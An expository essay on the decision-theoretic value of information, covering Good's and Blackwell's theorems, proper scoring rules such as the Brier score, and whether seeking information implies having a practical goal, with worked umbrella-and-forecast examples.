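# The value of information, and whether seeking it presupposes a practical goal

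## What it means for information to have value

The value of information is a concept from decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. It measures how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before choosing than by choosing straight away. Economists, engineers and designers of artificial agents use it to judge whether a survey, an experiment or a sensor is worth its price.

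On this account, a fact is valuable only to someone with a decision to make, and only so far as it could lead that person to decide better. If that is right, a person with no decision to make has no reason to seek information, and a machine that keeps seeking it, even when doing so takes time or resources, would seem to have a goal. The mathematics behind the claim about people is simple and secure. The claim about machines is much less secure, and it matters to researchers who hope to build machines that find things out without having any goal.

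### Credences, options and updating

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone who thinks rain and no rain equally likely has credence 0.5 in each. A decision problem is a set of options, each with a utility in every possible state of the world. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent values the outcome. To find an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies its utility in each state by the credence in that state and adds the results. According to the standard theory of choice, the agent should choose an option with the highest expected utility.

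When the agent receives evidence, they update by conditioning. After a forecast of rain, for example, their new credence in rain equals their old credence in rain given that forecast. For a state s and a piece of evidence e, this conditional credence is P(s | e) = P(s and e) / P(e). The new credences may favour a different option.

*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) defines the practical value of a set of credences, in a given state of the world, as the utility of the option they lead the agent to choose. Their accuracy matters only insofar as it affects that choice. The value of gathering evidence is then the value of the credences the agent will hold after responding to it. Pettigrew credits the definition to the philosopher Janina Hosiasson, who published it in 1931, and notes that Frank Ramsey, David Blackwell and I. J. Good also gave it.

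The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning something, minus that of choosing without learning it:

VOI = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here a ranges over the options, e ranges over the pieces of evidence that might turn up, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of an option once the agent has updated on e. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang 2022) defines the same difference for a "signal", the economist's term for any source whose output depends on the state of the world. The two terms differ only in when the agent chooses. In the first term the agent chooses after learning e and can pick a different option for each e, while in the second it must choose one option beforehand. If the same option is best for every e, the terms are equal and the value is zero.

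### An umbrella and a forecast

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 in any weather, since it keeps its owner dry but is a nuisance to carry. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Without more information, leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is more than the 6 from taking it, so the owner leaves it at home.

Someone who knew the weather in advance would take the umbrella on wet days and leave it on dry ones, for an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.8.

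A real forecast is less reliable. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, whether the day turns out wet or dry. It predicts rain with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and that prediction raises the owner's credence in rain to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. Leaving the umbrella is then worth about 3.7, so the owner takes it and gets 6. The forecast predicts a dry day with probability 0.62. That prediction raises the owner's credence in dry weather to about 0.90, so leaving the umbrella is worth about 9.03. The average value with the forecast is 0.38 × 6 + 0.62 × 9.03 ≈ 7.88, so the forecast is worth 0.88.

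The same figure comes out of a count of the four things that can happen:

| Weather | Forecast | Probability | Utility without forecast | Utility with forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Rain | 0.24 | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Wet | Dry | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry | Rain | 0.14 | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Dry | Dry | 0.56 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

All of the value comes from the two rows in which the forecast changes what the owner does: 0.24 × 6 − 0.14 × 4 = 0.88. In one of those rows the change is for the worse. A useful source can still mislead on a particular day, and its value is an average over good days and bad ones. (Good's theorem is the result that, under standard assumptions, evidence that costs nothing never lowers this average.)

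If the umbrella were a poor one, worth only 2 in any weather, the forecast would be worth nothing. Even after a forecast of rain, leaving the umbrella at home would be worth about 3.7, so the owner would leave it whatever the forecast. A forecast of rain would nevertheless raise the owner's credence in rain from 0.30 to 0.63, as before. Perfect information would still be worth 0.6, because an owner certain of rain would carry even a poor umbrella.

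The value of news depends on whether it moves a credence past the point where the best option changes. That point is a 0.4 credence in rain for the good umbrella and 0.8 for the poor one. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica 2019) gives a similar example in which the best option changes at 0.5. News that moves a credence from 0.49 to 0.9 is then valuable, while an almost equal shift from 0.51 to 0.9 is worthless.

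### Why more information can be worth nothing

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone. Howard (1966) thought this made it useless for guiding decisions, because if ruin on the stock market and whale steak for supper were equally probable, learning of either would convey the same amount of information.

His own example was a company bidding for a contract. The company wins if it bids below its lowest rival, and its profit is then its bid minus its cost. Its cost could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost in advance would add 1/96 to that, whereas knowing the rival's bid would add 27/96. The rival's bid has only twice the range of the cost, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much, because the company can then decide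 whether to win and at what price.

In essence, an exercise in Liang's notes supposes that a question has two equally likely answers, an agent earns 1 for naming the right one, and an adviser is right three times in four. Consulting the adviser raises the agent's chance of success from 1/2 to 3/4. A second, independent adviser of the same quality adds nothing. If the two agree, the agent gives the same answer it would have given after hearing the first, and if they disagree, both answers are equally likely again, so switching gains nothing. But the second adviser may become useful if the decision changes. If the agent could also decline to answer and collect a sure 0.8, one adviser would not make answering worthwhile, but two who agreed would, because they would be right nine times in ten.

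The value of information also depends on when it arrives. *The Value of Information and Control*, part of artint.info's online textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of an agent that decides whether to check for smoke and then whether to call the fire department. Knowing whether somebody has tampered with the fire alarm is worth 1.3 units if the agent has that knowledge only for the second decision, and 1.7 if it has it for both.

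These values are the most one should pay for the information. In a 1970 paper, Howard imagined a philanthropist who pays a player $2,500 to guess how often a coin lands heads in the long run, minus a penalty of $1,000,000 times the squared error. A player who already has a fairly good idea of that frequency faces an expected penalty of $2,475 if they guess at once. Before guessing, the player can buy practice tosses for a fixed $500 plus $4 each. The best choice is to buy 149 tosses, which cost $1,096 and cut the expected penalty to $994, for a total of $2,090. At $25 a toss, the player should buy none, since even the first would reduce the expected penalty by only $24.50.

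### Practical and epistemic goals

The umbrella's owner wants to stay dry and the company wants a profit. These are practical goals, which are preferences about how the world turns out, apart from one's own beliefs. An epistemic goal is a preference about one's own beliefs, such as wanting them to be accurate or wanting a question settled. Someone who wants to know whether it rained during the Battle of Hastings, and will do nothing with the answer, has an epistemic goal. A doctor ordering a blood test may have both kinds of goal at once.

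Philosophers have usually treated the question of what to find out as a practical one. On the traditional picture, as Pettigrew describes it, people inquire in order to inform their practical decisions, and the theory of knowledge applies only once the evidence is in. Some people do inquire with no practical benefit in view, but the traditional view holds that nobody can have epistemic reasons for the actions that make up inquiry, such as walking to a window or setting up an apparatus. Recent work on inquiry disputes both claims. In one version of the theory of the value of information, which Pettigrew attributes to the philosopher Graham Oddie, the accuracy of the agent's credences replaces practical payoff.

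The formula does not settle this dispute, because it works for any utilities, whether they stand for dry clothes, money or the satisfaction of being right.

### From seeking information to having a goal

The argument that seeking information presupposes a practical goal, as reconstructed here, has four steps. Decision theory supports the first two far better than the last two.

1. Gathering information is rational only if its expected value exceeds its cost.
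2. Information has such value only if it could improve a choice the agent cares about.
3. A system that selectively gathers information at a cost acts as if it had such a choice.
4. So the system has a practical goal, at least implicitly.

Step 1 is close to Howard's rule that an experiment is worthwhile only if it improves the decision by more than it costs. Step 2 restates what happened with the poor umbrella and does not require the agent to know which choice is coming. Two readings of an instrument are at least as useful as one for every decision, since an agent can always ignore the second. Somebody who collects knowledge with no particular use in mind may expect to need some of it later.

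Decision theory starts with an agent that has utilities and works out what information the agent should seek. In the fire-alarm example, checking for smoke reduces utility by 20 units and brings no direct reward, yet it is part of the best plan after a report of fire. According to artint.info, an optimal policy often includes actions "whose only purpose is to find information", provided that later actions can depend on the result. An agent with a goal will therefore often seek information, but it does not follow that everything that seeks information has a goal.

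Frankel and Kamenica supply part of the missing direction. They prove that a score for how much information a piece of news contains matches the value of that news in some decision problem exactly when the score meets three conditions. News never scores below zero, news that leaves beliefs unchanged scores zero, and the order in which the agent reads several pieces doesn't change the total on average. Several standard measures meet these conditions, including the one that underlies expected information gain, which is how much an observation is expected to shift credences over hypotheses. A system that ranked its observations by such a score would therefore rank them just as an agent facing the matching decision would. This is good support for "acts as if". But the matching decision may involve little that resembles a plan to act on the world. In one of the decision problems Frankel and Kamenica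 use, the agent only reports a probability and receives a score for its accuracy.

That leaves four places where the argument could fail.

Better beliefs might be valuable in themselves. If a forecaster can reasonably care only about accuracy, then step 2 is false, unless "choice" includes the choice of what to believe. People who pay for news they cannot use raise the same problem, though an opponent can answer that these people are making a mistake.

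Even if beliefs can be valuable in themselves, wanting better ones might still be a practical goal. An agent's beliefs are part of the world, and improving them takes time, money and equipment that somebody else may want. The definitions above distinguish the two kinds of goal by what they aim at, but both could still lead to the same conduct. A strong enough wish to settle a question could have practical consequences as large as those of any ambition.

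Step 4 may not follow from step 3, because acting as if one had a goal may not amount to having one. A system is goal-directed if it selects its behaviour because of the outcomes that behaviour tends to produce. A program that has copied the questions of good investigators could ask useful questions without selecting them because of their outcomes. One way to tell the difference is to make the questions useless and see whether the program keeps asking them.

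Finally, the practical goal may belong to someone other than the one gathering the information. A weather service spends heavily on satellites and carefully chooses what they observe, but the people who use its forecasts decide whether to carry an umbrella.

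## Good's decision maker, offered free evidence

Free evidence is evidence that someone can gather without giving up or changing anything else of value. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved, in a three-page note, that someone with a decision to make can never expect to do worse by gathering it before deciding. The theorem is decision theory's best support for the claim that information matters because it improves choices, but it doesn't establish that information matters only for that reason.

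Good was answering a puzzle raised ten years earlier by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes Ayer's example of someone thinking of betting on a horse named Eclipse. The bettor could work out the probability of a win given only that the champion jockey will ride, or given that fact and everything else they know about the race. Ayer was criticizing the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On that view both figures are correct, each relative to its own evidence, and it is hard to see why the bettor should prefer the second. Good answered that bets based on more evidence have at least as high an expected utility as bets based on less, and often a higher one.

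### The proof

Suppose an agent must choose one option and can first see the result of a free experiment. Let a* be the option they would choose without seeing the result. The proof has three steps.

1. After any result e, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility given e. Since a* is still available, the chosen option is at least as good: maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a* | e).

2. This is true for every result, so it is also true on average. Multiplying both sides by P(e) and adding over all the results gives Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ Σₑ P(e) · EU(a* | e).

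3. The right-hand side equals EU(a*). The agent's present credence in each state is the average of the credences they might have after the experiment, P(s) = Σₑ P(e) · P(s | e), so the expected utility of any fixed option is the average of its expected utilities after the experiment. And since a* was the best option beforehand, EU(a*) = maxₐ EU(a).

The left-hand side is the expected utility of choosing after the experiment, and the right-hand side is the expected utility of choosing without it. The value of the information is the left-hand side minus the right-hand side, so it cannot be negative.

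As with the poor umbrella, the value of the evidence is zero if a* remains at least as good as every alternative after every possible result. It is positive if the agent has any credence in a result after which a* would no longer be optimal. Pettigrew concludes that taking free evidence is always permissible, and rationally required when it might make the agent think their earlier choice suboptimal.

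In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), Savage reaches the same conclusion by pointing out that "the person is free to ignore the observation". His example is a shopper who can buy zero, one, two or three pounds of grapes without knowing whether they are poor, fair or excellent. Without tasting, the best choice is one pound, with an expected utility of 1. The shopper can first taste a few grapes, and the taste has five possible outcomes, from discouraging to encouraging. A plan assigns one of the four quantities to each outcome, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 plans. In four of these, the shopper buys the same quantity whatever the taste, so the best of the 1,024 must be at least as good as the best choice without tasting.

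The best plan is to buy 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds, depending on the outcome of the taste. Its expected utility is about 1.26, so the taste is worth about 0.26. Two of the five outcomes add nothing to this gain because the shopper still buys one pound. About three-quarters of the gain comes from the most encouraging outcome, after which the shopper buys three pounds instead of one.

### True evidence that misleads

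True evidence can lead a person to a worse choice, so the theorem can't be justified by saying that true evidence must improve beliefs and better beliefs must improve choices. Pettigrew gives an example. The weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors has a utility of 8 in any weather. Going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, for an expected utility of 7, so the agent plans to stay in. They then learn that it is either sunny or windy. Going out now has an expected utility of 10, so they go out. But it is windy, and they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got indoors.

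The evidence was true and the agent responded to it correctly. But before finding out whether it was raining, the agent had to consider all three kinds of weather. Finding out would gain them 6 if it was sunny, lose them 2 if it was windy, and change nothing if it was rainy, so the expected gain was (6 − 2) / 3, or about 1.33. Somebody who knew it was windy could have told the agent not to ask, but the agent was right to ask, given their own credences.

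### Where the theorem fails

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out several conditions on which the proof depends. One is that the experiment does not change the relevant facts. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. Another condition is that the agent is certain of responding well to the evidence. Someone who expects a captor to make them believe the opposite of whatever they observe has good reason not to look, and so does someone who knows they will then choose the worst option available.

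Other failures are more controversial. The proof assumes that the possible pieces of evidence divide up the possibilities without overlapping. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in sixty directions, and which an observer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, although the truth is odd, and a hand at an even position misleads in the same way. Suppose a bet on odd or on even costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, the observer declines both bets, but after looking they always buy the losing one. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers dispute this account of what the observer learns. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem also does not extend to imprecise credences,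 which are ranges of probability instead of single numbers, under the plausible existing theories of how to choose with them. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory too, which judges an act partly by what the act indicates about the state of the world. As Skyrms explains, an agent who follows that theory may refuse a free look into a box of money because accepting would be a sign that a skilled predictor had left the box empty. In all these cases, the agent for whom free evidence has negative value has a decision to make, so none of them shows that evidence has value to an agent who has no decision to make.

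### Earlier proofs

Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a version of the theorem before Good did, in 1931, after spending an academic year at Cambridge. She compared two people making the same series of bets, one of whom knew more about each event, and showed that the better-informed bettor could expect to gain at least as much. Torsell illustrates her argument with coins drawn from a bag. On average the coins are fair, but red ones land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%. If there are no other colours, 40% of the coins must be red. A bettor who wins or loses 1 on each toss can expect to gain nothing without seeing the colour, but one who sees it will bet on heads for red coins and tails for blue ones, and can expect to gain 0.48 a toss.

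Frank Ramsey had a proof in the 1920s, in a note published posthumously as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). He drew a graph of the expected utility of an agent's best choice against their credence in some proposition. The curve bends upwards because an agent who is nearly certain either way can choose more suitably than one who is unsure. An experiment with two possible results will either raise or lower the agent's credence, and the two new credences average out to the present one. The average utility after the experiment therefore lies on the straight line between the points on the curve for those two credences. The value of the experiment is the height of that line above the curve at the present credence.

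Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954. Good thought the main value of his own note might be that it connected Ayer's puzzle to rational choice, a connection he wrote that seventeen distinguished philosophers of science had overlooked. Ayer had asked about evidence the bettor already possessed, while the theorem is about making a new observation. Good replied that consulting what one already knows is itself an observation, usually of negligible cost.

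### Why the value depends on a decision

Good's theorem shows that free evidence never has negative value. The separate claim that information is worthless to someone with no decision to make follows from the definition of the value of information, which counts only the payoff of later choices.

Suppose the agent in Pettigrew's example has to go out whatever the weather. If they learn that it is not raining, their expected utility rises from 7 to 10, and if they learn that it is raining, it falls to 1. The average is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 = 7, the same as before. With only one option, the two terms of the formula are equal for any evidence. The definition doesn't include the change in the agent's credences, which may be large, or any delight or dismay they may feel at the news.

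Several people who developed the theory recognised that they were leaving something out. Hosiasson wrote that her answer was an epistemological one "only from a pragmatistic point of view". Skyrms begins by allowing that knowledge may be an end in itself, then turns to its use in making decisions. The statistician Lindley instead proposed a measure based on Shannon's theory, now known as expected information gain, for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". By his measure, finding out whether it is raining is informative even to the agent who has to go out either way.

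Step 2 of the argument, that information has value only if it could improve a choice the agent cares about, therefore depends on accepting the definition of "value". Someone who values accurate beliefs for their own sake can accept Good's proof and still reject step 2, because they mean something wider by the word.

A defender of the argument might keep the narrow definition and treat the satisfaction of knowing separately, as Savage's accounting allows. He subtracts the cost of an observation from the value of the choice it informs, and he includes in the cost any effect of the knowledge on the person who has it. He suggests that a sick person might reasonably refuse to find out whether they are dying if knowing would make the rest of their life agony. He also notes that the cost can be negative, as it is for a cook who tastes the broth.

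On this accounting, a person who enjoys knowing things could rationally gather information that is useless for any decision, because its value would be zero but its cost would be negative. Steps 1 and 2 would both be true of this person, but it would not follow that they had a practical choice in mind. That conclusion would require the cost to still be positive after subtracting the person's enjoyment, and an observer who sees only the time and money spent cannot tell whether it is.

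Savage was wary of explaining behaviour by private satisfactions. He says that a pilot who risks his life in a stunt to impress his colleagues does so in exchange for advertising. If the pilot wants only to prove his courage to himself, the theory can still account for the stunt, but less convincingly, and a theory that can always find such a motive may become a tautology. A taste for knowledge raises the same problem if the only evidence for it is that the person seeks knowledge.

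### Blackwell's theorem

Good's theorem compares having evidence with having none. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell addressed the more general problem of comparing two experiments, which economists call "signals".

One experiment is more informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if someone could reproduce the second by adding random noise to the results of the first. Suppose a laboratory reports the results of a blood test, and a clerk passes them on but reverses one in ten at random. The laboratory's report is more informative than the clerk's. Blackwell's theorem states that the first experiment is more informative than the second exactly when every decision maker, in every decision problem, values the first at least as highly.

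Half of this is easy to see. Anyone who has the laboratory's report could use a ten-sided die to reverse one result in ten, which would put them in the same position as someone who had heard from the clerk, so they need never do worse. The harder half is that if adding noise to the first experiment cannot reproduce the second, the second is worth more for at least one decision. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the equivalence that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes. Good's theorem is the special case in which the second experiment always gives the same result and so provides no information.

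Many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked in this way. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a disease that costs 10 units of utility without treatment, and that treatment prevents this loss but has a cost of its own. A sensitive test is positive for everyone who is ill, but also for half of those who are healthy. A cautious test is negative for everyone who is healthy, but also for half of those who are ill. Each test is worth something for one of the treatments below and nothing for the other:

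| | Gentle treatment, cost 1 | Harsh treatment, cost 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the sensitive test | 0.25 | 0 |
| Value of the cautious test | 0 | 0.5 |

If the treatment is gentle, a doctor with no test would treat every patient. A negative result on the sensitive test makes it certain that the patient is healthy, so the doctor can withhold the treatment. A negative result on the cautious test still leaves a one-in-three chance of illness, which is enough to justify a gentle treatment, so the doctor would still treat everyone. If the treatment is harsh, a doctor with no test would treat nobody. A positive result on the cautious test makes illness certain, which justifies the treatment, but a positive result on the sensitive test raises the chance only to two in three, which is too low.

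### An agent that does not know what it will have to decide

Suppose an agent thinks it may face any of several decision problems, and the evidence has no bearing on which one arises. The value of the evidence is then the average of its values in the separate problems, weighted by the agent's credence that each will arise. By Good's theorem, none of these values is negative, so the average is positive if the evidence would help with at least one problem the agent thinks possible.

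Almost all evidence would be useful for some decision. Savage calls an observation "utterly irrelevant" if the probability of each result is the same in every state of the world, and he shows that only such an observation is worthless whatever the available options. Any other observation might change the agent's credence in something, and for any such change there is a bet that makes the observation useful. Suppose one result would raise the agent's credence in a claim from 0.30 to 0.31, and the agent will be offered a bet that costs 0.305 and pays 1 if the claim is true. The observation is worth something because the agent would decline the bet without it but accept the bet after that result.

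Almost any information may therefore be worth something to an agent that doesn't know which decisions it will face, though the amount may be tiny. If the favourable result comes up half the time, and the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the bet will be offered, the observation is worth 0.0000025. Even a very small fee or delay would outweigh it. Uncertainty about the future can justify gathering nearly any kind of information that takes little money or time, but it cannot justify spending much on a particular piece without some idea of the decisions to come. A doctor who could run only one of the two tests would have to guess which treatment was more likely to be available.

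If almost any information may turn out to be useful, an agent's goal is hard to identify from the information it gathers. Pruss (2025) compared experiments by how accurate they can be expected to make a person's credences, under every proper way of scoring accuracy, and found that this comparison goes back to Blackwell's 1953 paper. An agent that always picks the more informative of two experiments may be preparing for decisions it can't foresee, or may only want accurate beliefs.

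## A forecaster who cares only about accuracy

Suppose a forecaster has no practical use for a forecast and only wants their credence in rain to be accurate. Under the definition used so far, a second opinion is worth nothing to them. Oddie (1997), in *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value*, asked why such a person should do an experiment at all, since its result might upset credences they are happy with. He answered that credences can have value of their own. An experiment is then worth doing if it could change what a person thinks, even if it could not affect their actions.

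If Oddie is right, step 2 of the argument is false, unless adopting a credence counts as making a choice.

### Scoring a credence

The best-known measure of accuracy is squared error, also called the Brier score. A credence of x in rain has a squared error of (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it does not, so the best score is 0 and the worst is 1. For example, a credence of 0.3 has a squared error of 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it does not. For credences in several claims, the score is the average of their squared errors.

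Someone whose own credence in rain is p can work out the squared error they should expect from any credence x:

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is smallest when x equals p. A forecaster with a credence of 0.3 expects a squared error of 0.21 from that credence, 0.25 from a credence of 0.5, and 0.30 from a credence of 0. Squared error is therefore a strictly proper scoring rule, a measure of accuracy by which forecasters always expect their own credence to score better than any other. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) note that such rules encourage forecasters to assess carefully and report honestly.

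Some natural measures lack this property. If the penalty is the plain distance between the credence and the truth, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 from their own credence but only 0.30 from a credence of 0, so they expect to do better by reporting that rain is impossible. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives an example in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn holding one red, one green and one blue ball. A person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour has a total distance from the truth of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person with a credence of 0 in each colour has a total distance of only 1, even though their credences rule out every possible outcome.

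### Why evidence improves expected accuracy

Oddie proved that free evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's credences, and that it raises it whenever the evidence might change those credences. Pettigrew states the theorem for any strictly proper score, assuming that the person updates by conditioning and that the possible pieces of evidence do not overlap.

The proof is the same as for Good's theorem, with credences in place of options. After any result, the person's new credences have at least as high an expected score, calculated from the new credences, as the old ones. Evidence gains value more easily here than in a practical decision, where the best option often stays the same when credences shift. Strict propriety makes exactly one set of credences best, so any shift changes the best option.

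The forecast from the umbrella example shows the difference. The owner's credence in rain starts at 0.3 and moves to about 0.632 after a forecast of rain, or about 0.097 after a forecast of dry weather. The squared error then changes as follows:

| Weather | Forecast | Probability | Squared error without forecast | Squared error with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Rain | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.136 |
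| Wet | Dry | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.816 |
| Dry | Rain | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.399 |
| Dry | Dry | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

The forecast reduces the expected squared error from 0.21 to about 0.143. This reduction of 0.067 is the same for both umbrella owners, even though the forecast was worth 0.88 to the owner of the good umbrella and nothing to the owner of the poor one.

The theorem is compatible with strict propriety, though the two can seem to conflict. Strict propriety means that a forecaster expects their current credence to score better than any other particular credence. Pettigrew points out that gathering evidence is a plan, which produces different credences in different states of the world. The forecaster expects 0.3 to be more accurate than either 0.632 or 0.097, but they expect to do better still by having 0.632 after one forecast and 0.097 after the other.

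In two rows of the table, which together have a probability of 0.2, a false forecast makes the credence less accurate. True evidence can also do harm, as it can in practical decisions. In Pettigrew's example, someone has a credence of 0.1 in sun, 0.4 in wind and 0.5 in rain, and it is in fact sunny. They learn that it is not raining, which raises their credence in sun to 0.2 and in wind to 0.8. Although they are now more confident of the truth, their average squared error rises from 0.407 to 0.427 because they are also much more confident that it is windy.

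Pettigrew describes extensions of Oddie's theorem by Wayne Myrvold, by Alejandro Pérez Carballo, and by Kevin Dorst and co-authors. The last of these covers some cases in which the possible pieces of evidence overlap. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends both the practical and the accuracy versions to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light.

Pettigrew also reports an exact condition under which a person expects a way of changing their mind to improve their accuracy, for a broad class of strictly proper scores. The person must trust their future credences, meaning that if they suppose their later credence in a claim will be at least t, their credence in the claim under that supposition must also be at least t. The umbrella's owner meets this condition. For example, their later credence in rain will be at least 0.6 only if they hear a forecast of rain, and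 their current credence in rain given that forecast is 0.632.

The unmarked clock, whose hand an observer can read only to within one position, shows that some kinds of overlapping evidence can improve accuracy overall while reducing practical value. An observer who thinks every position equally likely expects a look at the clock to reduce their average squared error, because it rules out most of the positions. But the look also lowers their credence in the truth about whether the position is odd or even from 1/2 to 1/3, which raises their squared error on that question from 0.25 to 0.44. If they can bet only on odd or even, looking loses them money even though it improves their overall accuracy.

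### Accuracy as success in many decisions

Someone who thinks information is valuable only for decisions has a good reply to Oddie. They can say that accuracy summarizes how well a credence would serve in decisions the forecaster can't yet foresee. The mathematics behind this reply comes from Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), and squared error is the easiest case.

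Suppose a person must decide whether to act. Acting brings a loss of c if the event does not happen, and not acting brings a loss of 1 − c if it does. For someone with credence p in the event, the expected loss is (1 − p)c from acting and p(1 − c) from not acting. Acting is therefore better exactly when p is above the threshold c.

Both umbrellas fit this pattern. Carrying the good umbrella on a dry day loses 4 units of utility, and leaving it at home on a wet day loses 6. Dividing each loss by their total of 10 gives 0.4 and 0.6, and the first of these is the threshold. For the poor umbrella, the losses are 8 and 2, so the threshold is 0.8.

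Now suppose the person has credence x but doesn't know which threshold they will face, and thinks every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the event happens, they lose 1 − c for every threshold above x, because they will have failed to act. Their average loss is

∫ₓ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − x)²/2

If the event does not happen, they lose c for every threshold below x, because they will have acted for nothing. Their average loss is

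∫₀ˣ c dc = x²/2

Doubling these losses gives the two squared errors, (1 − x)² and x². Someone who wants a low squared error therefore ranks credences the same way as someone who wants to do well in a decision whose threshold is completely unknown.

The doubling disappears in an example of Levinstein's. Someone offers a person a bet that pays $2 if an event happens, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. The squared error of the person's credence then equals their expected loss in dollars, compared with someone who knows whether the event will happen. If the event is rain, the forecast is worth up to 6.7 cents to the umbrella owner.

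The calculation also shows where the forecast's value comes from:

| Threshold | Without the forecast | With the forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Act | Act | 0 |
| 0.2 | Act | Act only if it predicts rain | 0.064 |
| 0.3 | Either | Act only if it predicts rain | 0.126 |
| 0.4 (good umbrella) | Do not act | Act only if it predicts rain | 0.088 |
| 0.6 | Do not act | Act only if it predicts rain | 0.012 |
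| 0.8 (poor umbrella) | Do not act | Do not act | 0 |

The forecast has value only for thresholds between 0.097 and 0.632, the two credences it can produce. At lower thresholds the person acts regardless of the forecast, and at higher ones they never act. The average value over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is 0.034, and doubling it gives 0.067, the reduction in expected squared error from the forecast. Multiplying the entry for the good umbrella by its total stakes of 10 gives 0.88, which is what the forecast was worth to the umbrella's owner.

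### Different scores for different decisions

In Levinstein's presentation of Schervish's method, each threshold has a weight that combines how likely the person is to face it with how much would be at stake. Adding up the weighted losses always produces a proper score, and every proper score, apart from a few exotic cases, can be produced this way. The score is strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere, which means that the person doesn't rule out any range of thresholds.

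Weighting all thresholds equally gives squared error. Weighting each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. These weights are largest near 0 and 1, so the score suits someone whose important decisions concern very likely or very unlikely events. Levinstein's example is insurance against a house fire, where credences of 0.01 and 0.0001 justify quite different premiums. The spherical score puts most weight on thresholds near 0.5 and suits someone deciding whether to buy baseball tickets or cancel a picnic.

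Two people who want accurate credences can therefore disagree about which evidence to gather. Levinstein imagines Alice, who has a credence of 0.5 that her baseball team has won. She could look up the pitcher, which would move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25. Or she could consult a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the winner and otherwise tells her nothing. If she measures accuracy by squared error, she should look up the pitcher, since this leaves an expected error of 0.1875 instead of 0.2. If she uses the logarithmic score, she should consult the other source, which leaves an expected penalty of about 0.55 instead of 0.56.

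The thresholds explain the disagreement. Finding out who is pitching helps only with decisions whose thresholds lie between 0.25 and 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5, it is worth 0.125, while the other source is worth 0.05. At a threshold of 0.1, the pitcher's name is worth nothing because Alice would act either way, but the other source is still worth 0.01. The logarithmic score gives more weight to extreme thresholds, so it gives a higher value to the source that might make Alice certain.

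This result is awkward for anyone who thinks accuracy alone can guide inquiry, because they must either show that one score is correct or accept that people may care about accuracy in different ways. Levinstein can say instead that the right score depends on the decisions a person expects to face. He can also explain why scores should be proper, since a sum of losses from decisions automatically yields a proper score. Someone who starts from accuracy alone needs a further argument to rule out using plain distance from the truth as a score.

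### Measures of information and the decisions behind them

Frankel and Kamenica use three conditions to identify measures of information that match the value of news in some decision problem. One is that the total amount of information in several pieces of news should be the same on average, whatever order somebody reads them in. Measuring information by the distance a credence moves violates this condition. Suppose an agent with a credence of 0.5 can read two reports, a full one that settles the question and a partial one that would move the credence to 0.25 or 0.75. If the agent reads the full report first, the credence moves by 0.5 and the partial report adds nothing. If they read the partial report first, the credence moves by 0.25 and then by another 0.375 on average, for a total of 0.625. The value of information does not depend on reading order in this way in any decision problem.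 With squared distance, the average total is 0.25 in either order.

Frankel and Kamenica prove that no measure of information that obeys the usual rules of distance can match the value of information in a decision problem. The measures that do match are also the only ones that can be used to pay an informant without ever giving them a reason to delay revealing what they know.

Each matching measure has a corresponding measure of uncertainty, and the average amount of information in the news equals the average fall in that uncertainty. In the umbrella example, a forecast of rain moves the credence by 0.332, and a dry forecast moves it by 0.203. The average of the squared movements, weighted by the probability of each forecast, is again 0.067, which is the fall in expected squared error.

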